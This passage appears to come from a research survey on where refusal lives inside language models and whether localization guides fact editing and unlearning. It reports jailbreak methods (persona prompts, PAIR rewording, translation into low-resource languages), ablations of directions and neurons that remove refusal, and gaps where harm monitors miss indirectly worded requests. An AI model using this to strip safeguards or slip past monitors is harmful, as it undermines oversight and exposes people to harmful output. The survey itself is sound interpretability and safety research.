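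This result bears on the premise that the best place to change refusal is the site that carries it. Someone who chose the layer where harm becomes readable (layer 7) or the layer where the decision settles (layer 20) would miss the layers that responded most to steering. The result comes from one model, and steering is not the same as changing the weights, but it shows how far apart these three locations can be.

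COAI Research also isolated internal features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing them eliminated refusal, but activating them on harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength, so they were necessary but not sufficient for refusal. Strengthening them might therefore have failed as a repair. Zhao and colleagues did produce refusals by adding their harmfulness direction, perhaps because a direction averaged over many prompts includes more of what the later layers respond to.

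*SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip some layers to save computation, gives a small example of the same gap between recognising harm and refusing. Its probe at layer 16 detected harm with an AUC of 0.946. In two cases that the probe clearly marked as harmful, running or skipping a single later layer still determined whether the model refused.

### Is recognition intact when refusal fails?

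Repairing the later stages makes sense only if the earlier ones work. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons to think they often do. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also left the harm signal largely unchanged. The researchers turned that signal into a detector, Latent Guard, which caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

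Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that recognition often fails along with refusal. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions that differed in how openly they stated their aim. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect. For 86% of the requests whose outcome changed, two graders both rated at least one answer as harmful when judged against the original request, so the difference was not due to the indirect requests being milder.

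Karne then measured the harm signal at the last token of the request, in standard deviations of the signal on ordinary prompts. Refused requests averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on the wording, and answered ones between 1.2 and 1.5. Karne's version of Latent Guard flagged only 24% of the indirect requests that the model answered. Its threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of ordinary prompts, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result. A further experiment suggests that such signals partly track blunt wording. Karne computed a direction from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests and added it to the activations of a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. The classifier then flagged 96% of the answered requests, up from 26%, though their text had not changed.

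Both kinds of failure can occur in the same model. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful requests into 17 other languages and tested three models. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, probes generally detected harm well (AUC of at least 0.85), even where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the late layers. Strengthening the components that produce refusal might help with the Turkish requests, but with the Yoruba ones, later blocks may have little harm signal left to use.

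Researchers can also disagree about which stage failed. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal, while requests disguised as code lowered both. When an automated method called PAIR reworded the requests, the harm signal was suppressed and the refusal signal was active. Weng and colleagues found nearly the opposite for PAIR, where harm was still partly readable but refusal was written weakly. Chua and colleagues measured harm in a late layer at the end of the request, while Weng and colleagues measured it in attention outputs at the end of the prompt. A developer would choose a different repair depending on which measurement they trusted.

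### What the split means for repair

When a model recognises harm but fails to refuse, the fault could lie in the attention heads that carry information about harm to the end of the prompt, the middle layers that process it, the MLP blocks that produce refusal, or a component that works against them. A repair does not have to target the component that failed or act before the answer starts. Chua and colleagues found that even when the prompt had suppressed the harm signal, it returned while the model was writing a harmful answer.

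Their own repair method, HARC, applies this finding by fine-tuning a model so that the harmfulness and refusal directions become active together on harmful requests, both at the end of the prompt and during the first 32 tokens of the answer. It does this in late layers, where the two directions are furthest apart. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and over-refusal fell below the level of the original models. HARC's training also includes ordinary examples of refusal, so these figures do not isolate the effect of activating the two directions together.

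Weng and colleagues used the two signals without editing any weights. Their system measures harm recognition and refusal writing before the model answers, then decides whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. They averaged three error rates over eight models: successful jailbreaks, refusals of ordinary requests, and refusals of harmless requests that the model had refused before. The average was 61.6% with no reminder and 39.5% with the best fixed reminder. The system reduced it to 38.1% using recognition alone, 35.0% using writing alone and 30.3% using both. Each signal therefore provides some information about failures that the other doesn't.

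If recognition itself has failed, a later edit that catches more harmful requests will also refuse more harmless ones. When Karne lowered the threshold on Gemma's harm signal until it flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, it still missed half of the indirect harmful requests that Gemma had answered. A repair that only made refusal more sensitive to that signal would face the same trade-off. Recognition can be improved, at least in a separate classifier. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, its detection rate on the answered indirect requests rose from 24% to 89%, with false alarms on about 1% of indirect harmless prompts. However, false alarms rose from 0.4% to 9.4% on harmless requests that contain a violent word, such as a question about killing a computer process.

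## Whether refusal is concentrated in a few components or spread over many

Anyone who tries to repair refusal at one site assumes that it is concentrated there. The best-known evidence for such concentration is a 2024 finding that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal. Later work found more directions, and researchers looking for the components that produce them have reported sets ranging from 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons to almost half of its earlier blocks.

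### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* covered 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the chosen direction from the residual stream made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. By these tests, the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

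However, the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token position, so the result doesn't show which heads or MLP blocks produce it. They had also picked the most effective of many candidate directions, so others might work too.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that others do. Instead of subtracting averages, they used gradients to search for directions that control refusal and have little effect on harmless requests. They then extended the search to whole regions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

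r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below 0

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. The λs cannot be negative because a negative amount of b would work against refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider.

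Two directions at right angles can still belong to the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one such direction also weakened the other in later layers. They called two directions independent only if removing either one left the other's cosine similarity with the residual stream unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test and controlled refusal better than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, their effects were cumulative, but directions after the fourth added little.

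This is good evidence that refusal can be controlled in more than one way, but a gradient search may find paths that the model doesn't normally use, a problem Makelov and colleagues raised. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised prompts could suppress one of their independent directions. Text can therefore affect that direction, but the model may not use it when processing ordinary requests.

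Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal rate on requests that the model should decline rose from 50% to between 92% and 100%, while over-refusal rose from 50% to between 93% and 100%. Both rates started at 50% because the researchers built the test set that way. Differences between the directions' effects would be hard to see with rates this close to 100%, but the two rates also rose together at lower steering strengths.

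The directions did change the wording. The one computed from requests that treat the model as a person produced text emphasizing that the model was not human, and the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

To explain the shared effect, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few. The 11 directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of partly the same features. The core features don't explain all refusals, though, since removing the safety direction left about 30% to 50% of the refusals in categories unrelated to safety.

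These results suggest that adding a direction is an imprecise way to strengthen refusal, whichever category the direction comes from. How researchers compute the direction may matter more. At the same level of over-refusal, models refused more harmful requests with Wollschläger and colleagues' learned directions than with difference-in-means directions.

### Small sets of neurons, heads and blocks

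The strongest claims that refusal is concentrated are about neurons. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons were mostly in the last tenth of the layers. In tests on 100 harmful prompts, silencing them cut refusals by more than half in six of eight chat models. The refusal rate fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B.

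These figures come from searching the responses for typical refusal phrases. When a language model scored how far the responses complied, the scores were only 6% higher on average for the Llama models and 31% higher for the Qwen models. Many responses had apparently lost the wording of a refusal without becoming very harmful, which would make sense if late neurons mainly control the wording.

Herring and colleagues found similar neurons in the base models, where silencing them had no consistent effect. They conclude that post-training gives existing neurons a new function. But most of the base models refused fewer than a fifth of the prompts before any neurons were silenced, so silencing them could not have reduced refusals by much.

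Repairing refusal requires amplifying the selected neurons instead of suppressing them, and Herring and colleagues give only examples of this. When they doubled the neurons' activations on a question about picking a lock, Llama-3.2-1B refused more firmly, but Qwen2.5-3B began repeating itself. Amplifying a set of neurons can therefore be a poor way to strengthen refusal even when refusal depends on them.

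Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, let an optimiser choose the components. Their method gives each attention head and neuron a switch and learns which switches to turn off, with a penalty that keeps the selected set small. They call the result a safety circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the answer depended on which units the optimiser could choose from:

| Units available | Heads selected | Neurons selected | Harmful requests answered without them |
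|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% |
| Heads only | 8.89% | none | 60.2% |
| Neurons only | none | 0.32% | 96.1% |

The intact model answered 0.8% of these requests. Removing the selected components also reduced its general abilities, though much less than it reduced refusal. For example, when both heads and neurons could be selected, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 69.7% to 64.2%.

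Yu and colleagues also looked for a circuit that could refuse with the rest of the network switched off. The circuit they found had 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, so it was not the same set whose removal stopped refusal. They report that it answered none of the harmful requests, but this is weak evidence that it can refuse, because a network too damaged to write anything useful would also answer none.

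The two searches unsurprisingly gave different sets. Suppose that ten components each add 1 to a refusal score, and that the model refuses if the total is above 3. Any four components are enough for refusal, and there are 210 ways to choose them. Stopping refusal requires disabling seven, and there are 120 ways to do that. A search for the smallest sufficient set would return one of the 210 sets of four, while a search for the smallest set whose removal stops refusal would return one of the 120 sets of seven. Either could be mistaken for the only refusal circuit, although all ten components do the same job.

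*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* handles this problem better because it also tests the blocks that the search left out. In four open-weight models, steering only a selected 28% to 48% of the attention and MLP blocks upstream of the refusal direction kept 88% to 101% of the full steering effect. The excluded blocks largely failed to produce refusal when steered alone. Therefore, no completely separate set of blocks would have worked equally well, although a set that overlaps with the selected one might.

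A direction at layer 20 has 41 outputs feeding into it, and 28% to 48% of those would be roughly 11 to 20 outputs. That is far less than the whole network, but still much more than a single module that a developer could patch. Attention blocks supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which agrees with what Weng and colleagues found about harm recognition. MLP blocks' contributions were more spread out, and some worked against refusal.

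### Refusal in transplanted weights

Zong and colleagues also ran smaller weight-transplant tests on two pairs of models, with up to 30 prompts per condition, chosen in the same way as in the 100-prompt test described earlier. In all six combinations of model pair and harmful benchmark, transplanting the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting the attention weights, again without a control for size.

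They then moved the MLP weights in groups of four layers. At each step they added the group that, combined with those already moved, produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but in four of the searches their lead was one refusal or none. On one benchmark, these layers tied with four other groups in the first model pair, at 3 refusals out of 30, and no group produced any refusals in the second pair. A tie-break based on other kinds of safe answers decided both searches. In the second pair's other two searches, layers 8 to 11 won by two refusals to one and by one to zero.

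The 100-prompt test, which used only the first pair, gives somewhat better support. Layers 8 to 11 transferred 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23, and caused only one refusal of a harmless prompt. But all the MLP weights together transferred 61, so even the best group accounts for a small part of what the safe model had learned.

In five of the six searches, at least one added group of the safe model's weights lowered the number of refusals. Three of these declines were only one or two prompts at a time and could be chance. The other two were larger, from 24 refusals to 19 and from 8 to 4, and different groups caused them. Since the safe model's layers were trained together, some may work properly only when the others are present. A developer therefore cannot assume that combining two edits that each increase refusal will increase it further.

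### Components that take over

The studies of self-repair described earlier did not measure self-repair in refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders and found signs of it. They searched for features necessary for refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found 2,538 in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Yet 1,656 of the Gemma features and 77 of the Llama features were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter.

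These inactive features still affected refusal. When the researchers suppressed only the active features, refusal failed on 372 of 861 harmful prompts in Llama, compared with about 600 when they suppressed both kinds. In Gemma, it failed on 103 prompts, compared with about 280. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect in either model. Prakash and colleagues conclude that some features stay dormant until others are suppressed and then take over, which would be a hydra effect in refusal.

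The evidence for this is stronger in Gemma than in Llama. In Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active on fixed system tokens, nearly always the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token comes before the request, and attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so activity there cannot depend on what the user asked. Those features cannot be a second detector of harm, and their activation may be a general reaction to the intervention. When Prakash and colleagues activated the dormant features directly on harmless requests, Gemma began to refuse and called meditation illegal. Llama did not refuse, though it produced stray uses of "no".

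Redundancy between layers is also difficult to establish. In a replication of the single-direction experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, removing each layer's own refusal direction had the same effect even when the procedure skipped layer 12, where the direction was strongest. But the residual stream carries layer 12's signal forward, so an intervention at layer 13 can still remove it. The result is therefore equally consistent with many layers producing refusal independently and with a single signal passing through them all.

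### Different training, different maps

Even the same base model can end up with concentrated or widely spread refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, using three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that include written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers, so it used a different dataset.

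In Llama, the strongest component after ordinary fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the MLP block of layer 31, which supported refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, the tested components had similar, positive effects after both ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, while a few MLP blocks had uneven effects after training with reasoning. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods.

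Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether their component rankings stayed the same when they resampled the prompts. For Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.93 after training with reasoning, but only 0.45 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. When many components contribute about equally, chance partly determines which one ranks first. If a developer had used a different sample of prompts to decide which component of such a model to patch, they might have chosen a different one.

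How spread out refusal is also doesn't predict how well a model refuses. Gemma's refusal was similarly spread out after ordinary fine-tuning and after ORPO, but attacks succeeded on 44.2% of adversarial prompts in one case and 3.4% in the other.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to strengthen refusal by steering. Steering a single highly ranked head did little for Gemma after ordinary fine-tuning and made Llama repeat itself. Steering whole layers worked better, but the layers with the largest patching effects were not the best to steer. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering those layers lowered attack success by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 18.8 points for the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most. Qwen showed a similar gap after ordinary fine-tuning (10.8 points against 28.2), but steering the more effective layers also destroyed its performance on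 a test of general knowledge.

### Why the maps disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "located". Herring and colleagues found refusal neurons in the last tenth of the layers, while Zong and colleagues transferred only 8 of 100 refusals by moving the last five of 28 layers. Both results can be true of the same network. Late neurons may be necessary because they produce the words of a refusal, yet fail to cause one in an unsafe model whose earlier layers don't give them the right input.

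The units also differ, so the percentages are not comparable. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, so 0.1% of its MLP neurons is about 460. If these were spread over ten layers, refusal would involve only 0.1% of the neurons but almost a third of the MLP blocks. Features are less stable units than neurons or blocks. Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

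The location of refusal also differs between models. In Zong and colleagues' first pair of models, the second half of the network transferred 44 of 100 refusals and the first half 24. In the second pair, on one benchmark, the first half transferred 18 of 30 and the second half none. Knowing where refusal is located in one model may therefore not help locate it in another, even when both have about the same number of parameters.

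Refusal is located in particular components only in a weak sense. It is spread unevenly, since the sets of components that researchers locate usually affect refusal much more than random or excluded sets do. But nobody has shown that any of these sets is the only one that could produce refusal, and Eswar and colleagues produced it through largely different rows of the weight matrices depending on the scoring method they used. A component's causal score also doesn't show which of several workable sets would be best to edit.

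## Where facts are stored and where they are best edited or removed

Premise 3 is that the best place to change a behaviour is the site that carries it. Researchers first tested this premise on factual knowledge. Facts make good test cases because the answer is usually a word or two, so it is easy to check whether an edit worked. The tests grew out of a 2022 paper that introduced one method for locating facts and another for rewriting them.

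### Causal Tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). To find where a model recalls the object, they developed Causal Tracing, a form of activation patching. In run 1, the model predicts "Seattle" from the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". Run 2 adds random noise to the subject's token vectors, which usually makes the model answer wrongly. Run 3 keeps the noise but restores one activation from run 1, at one layer and one token. Then

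tracing effect = P(Seattle in run 3) − P(Seattle in run 2)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The researchers concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these MLP blocks could store a given fact equally well. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak at the middle layers depends heavily on the use of noise, which weakens the evidence for particular layers.

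To rewrite a fact, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second matrix of a single MLP block. This matrix, W, turns the block's neuron activations, k, into its output, v = Wk. ROME treats it as a memory in which k identifies the subject and v holds what the model knows about that subject. Suppose the researchers want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. They first run the model on "The Space Needle" after 50 short random openings and average the neuron activations at the subject's last token, which gives k*. They then use gradients to search for an output v* that would make the model predict "Paris". A penalty discourages any v* that alters what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else. Finally, they change W so that it maps k* to v*:

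new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C measures how neuron activations vary together across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new W by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals v*, as required. Many other changes to W would also produce v*, but the formula gives the one that changes the block's output least, on average, for other subjects.

On 7,500 false facts, ROME made the false object more probable than the true one in 100% of cases for the original prompt and 96.4% for rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true object remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every original prompt, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

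Meng and colleagues then used ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Averaged over facts, edits at the subject's last token and at layer 18 carried over best to rephrased prompts. Layer 18 is close to the tracing peak at layer 15, and the researchers took this agreement as evidence that they had correctly identified where the model stores facts.

### Testing the link one fact at a time

Average tracing and editing results can point to the same layers even if the location of a particular fact doesn't tell you where to edit it. Suppose the tracing effect is largest at layer 3 for one fact, at layer 18 for another and at middle layers for most. If facts are best edited where they are stored, the first fact should be easier to change at layer 3 and the second at layer 18. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction.

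They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit this model somewhere in layers 4 to 9, yet for many of the facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact, the researchers inserted a false object with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured

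rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before the edit) / (1 − P before the edit)

where P is the probability of the false object. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, and a perfect edit scores 1. They compared each score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. Each tracing effect covered a window of five neighbouring MLP layers, and the researchers scaled it so that 1 meant complete recovery of the original probability.

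The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, so facts that tracing located there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues also asked how well one could predict the rewrite score from the layer, from the tracing effect, or from both. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for:

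R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the overall mean)

Always predicting the overall mean gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1. Using the edited layer's average score as the prediction gave 0.947. The tracing effect, which measures how strongly tracing linked the fact to that layer, gave 0.016 alone. Adding it to the layer-based prediction raised R² by only 0.001, to 0.948.

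Much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from failures at layer 28, the last layer tested, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer. Choosing among those other layers made little difference to the score, and there was little variation left for tracing to predict. The correlations within single layers aren't affected by the difference between layer 28 and the others, but they were also close to zero. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in other measures of success. For rephrased prompts, it explained 27.9%, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. For similar subjects whose facts should not change, it explained 1.1%, and tracing added 0.5 points.

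### Five kinds of edit

Knowing where a fact is stored could be more useful for erasing or strengthening it than for inserting a falsehood, so inserting a falsehood may be the wrong test. Hase and colleagues therefore defined four more editing problems, some of them closer to what Causal Tracing does. They tried four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT (which here spreads the change over five layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The table gives the range across these methods.

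| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Variation explained by layer | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make a false answer more probable | 67.7–94.7% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy | 6.7–75.1% | 0–1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less probable | 64.3–92.5% | 0–0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more probable | 38.3–90.5% | 0–1.1 points |
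| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer although the subject is noisy | 34.5–69.7% | 0.3–3.2 points |

Fact Amplification is the closest of these to strengthening refusal, because it raises the probability of a response that the model already tends to give. Even for this task, tracing added at most 1.1 points. These results also partly address the concern about ROME's near-perfect scores. When the researchers amplified facts by fine-tuning, the layer explained only about 40% of the variation, leaving about 60% that tracing could have explained.

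Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, where it added 2.7 points for fine-tuning at one layer and 3.2 points at five. Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it copies the conditions of Causal Tracing, since the model receives a noisy subject and must still produce the right answer. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input, because the other problems covered the remaining differences. Even in this case, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than following the tracing result.

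Another possible explanation is that each fact is spread thinly across every layer. The researchers tested this by separately analyzing 74 facts with large tracing effects in only a few layers. For ROME, the choice of layer explained 92.7% of the variation in this group, and adding the tracing effects raised that to 92.9%. The conclusions also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

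### Why tracing failed to predict editing

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. For example, a large enough addition to the residual stream at layer 6 could outweigh information that the model normally adds at layer 17. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, but applies to most of the network. Hase and colleagues would still find it surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model greatly, which suggests that later layers depend on receiving the right information at the right point.

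They also argue that tracing and editing are different problems. Causal Tracing finds activations that carry information while the model processes a prompt. Editing requires knowing which change to the weights would alter the model's answer, and the best place to make that change could be before, after or at the place where the information normally appears. If they are right, the tracing results can be correct and still be the wrong evidence for choosing which layer to edit.

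Tracing helped somewhat with broader choices. It drew attention to MLP blocks and to the last token of the subject, and Meng and colleagues found that edits at that token worked better than edits at other tokens. ROME's default of layer 6 also came from averaged tracing results, and its average rewrite score there was 99%. A fixed early-to-middle layer was therefore a good choice, but other layers also scored high, so it is hard to credit tracing for that success. Hase and colleagues also measured whether an edit disturbed the model's description of the subject's other properties, and later layers generally did better on this measure.

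The experiments used short English prompts with brief factual answers, and two models, released in 2019 and 2021, that had never been trained to refuse. They compared only whole layers, so they don't show whether choosing smaller parts, such as particular neurons, would have helped.

### Removing knowledge from known and random sites

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge. Researchers divide the data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Changing only the weights that store the forget set seems like an obvious way to protect everything else.

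In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first compared three existing localization methods with random selection. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct had to forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Each method ranked the output vectors of the MLP neurons, and the researchers trained only the top 10%. In both models, training a random 10% worked better than using any of the three methods, on both measures.

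One measure was the area under a curve showing how much the model retained as it forgot more. On this measure, the random site scored slightly higher than the best localization method in Llama (0.529 against 0.525) and more clearly so in OLMo (0.582 against 0.542). The other measure was how thoroughly a model had forgotten when its general usefulness had fallen to 95% of the original. In three follow-up tests on Llama, WAGLE, the best localization method on that model, scored slightly higher than random choice on the first measure in two tests but lower on the second measure in all three.

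These methods may have failed because they chose the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones. They trained all of a model's weights on the retain set. They then picked 10% of the neuron output vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set, so that everything the model learned from it had to be stored there. To remove that knowledge, they changed only those vectors in one condition and a non-overlapping random set of the same size in the other. The first condition is the best case for localization, because the location is already known. Earlier tests, including the one by Hase and colleagues and one by Wang and Veitch on truthful answers, had focused on particular localization methods.

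Lee and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on two models and scored each with both measures. Of the 16 comparisons, the true site did better in nine and the random site in seven. None of the differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Results were similar for a set of synthetic personal records. They also gave the optimiser more direct guidance by training the MLP outputs at each layer to match those of the model that had never seen the forget set. This worked about as well at the random site as at the true one.

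Neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, so one neuron can cancel another's contribution. Suppose a neuron that stores a fact adds 3 to the right answer's score. Training can reduce that contribution to 0 or make another neuron add −3. Both changes produce the same score, so the model's answers would look the same. But after the second change, the fact could return if a question in another format failed to activate the second neuron, or if further training weakened it, because the neuron that stores the fact never changed. Lee and colleagues tested neither possibility, so their experiment doesn't show whether a removal lasts longer when it is made at the true site.

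### Sites chosen by how a model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of leftover knowledge in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguish two ways of choosing where to edit. Output tracing scores components by their effect on the final answer, as in Causal Tracing or its faster gradient-based approximation, attribution patching. The other method finds the MLP blocks that look up a fact and add it to the residual stream, before other components extract it and turn it into an answer. They expected output tracing to favour the extraction stage, where an edit would block one way of getting the fact out but leave the fact itself in the stream.

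The researchers worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One set of facts was the sports that 1,567 athletes play. To find the lookup stage for these facts, they trained a probe at every layer to predict an athlete's sport, and selected the MLP blocks in the layers where its accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. For more varied facts, they used patching to find the components that affected the answer directly, then the MLP blocks that affected it most through those components. They fine-tuned each site to change or remove facts, adding loss terms to preserve other facts and general text prediction. The lookup, output-tracing and random sites had the same number of parameters.

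When the researchers assigned new sports to some of the athletes, edits at all the sites worked about equally well on the original form of question. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup site gave the new answer more reliably than models edited at the other localized sites, by more than 40%. A related experiment, in which the models had to forget which athletes play basketball, shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. A model that has forgotten should have low accuracy in the first two columns and high accuracy in the last two.

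| Site | Forgotten facts, original format | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Retained facts | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal Tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
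| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After training at the site chosen by attribution patching, the model seemed to have forgotten everything, yet it still answered three quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training at the lookup site worked much better, but so did training the whole model, which requires no localization. The table is therefore stronger evidence against output tracing than for the lookup site. The random site is a poor control because training there caused little forgetting even in the original format. In their editing experiments, the researchers tuned learning rates separately for only three kinds of site and used the rate that suited Causal Tracing for random components, although they found that the best rate depended strongly on the site. If they did the same here, that may explain part of the random site's failure.

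Relearning tests gave similar results. After assigning new sports to some athletes, the researchers retrained the models on the original answers for half of those athletes and tested the other half. Up to 63% of the original knowledge returned after edits at output-tracing sites, compared with about 20% after edits at the lookup site. However, editing random components, all MLP blocks or the whole model resisted relearning about as well as editing the lookup site. Relearning was a useful test only for this editing task, because in the others the facts came back either too easily or hardly at all, whichever site the researchers had edited.

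Probes help explain why output tracing did so badly. After edits at the sites it identified, a probe could still read the athlete's original sport from the early layers with nearly 100% accuracy. Editing the lookup site reduced that accuracy much more, and the new sport became readable earlier in the network. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also distinguishes suppressing knowledge from erasing it. It identifies weight vectors that encode hundreds of concepts in two open models and finds that existing unlearning methods hardly change them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made adversarial prompts less effective.

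These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo, Syed and colleagues chose one group of layers for a whole set of facts, while Hase and colleagues asked whether the choice of layer should vary from fact to fact. An early group of MLP blocks could be a good place to edit or remove most facts even if tracing each fact separately doesn't lead to a better choice.

### LACUNA and the missing control

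Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also chose in advance where the knowledge would be stored, but then tested whether it could return after being removed. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them. They then used three groups as the people to forget and the other three as the people to retain.

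Storing this information in an arbitrary place was fairly easy. The models memorised enough when each group had 5% of the weights, but not when it had 1% or 2%. Random single weights worked about as well as whole heads and neurons. These results fit the suggestion that many sites could store a fact.

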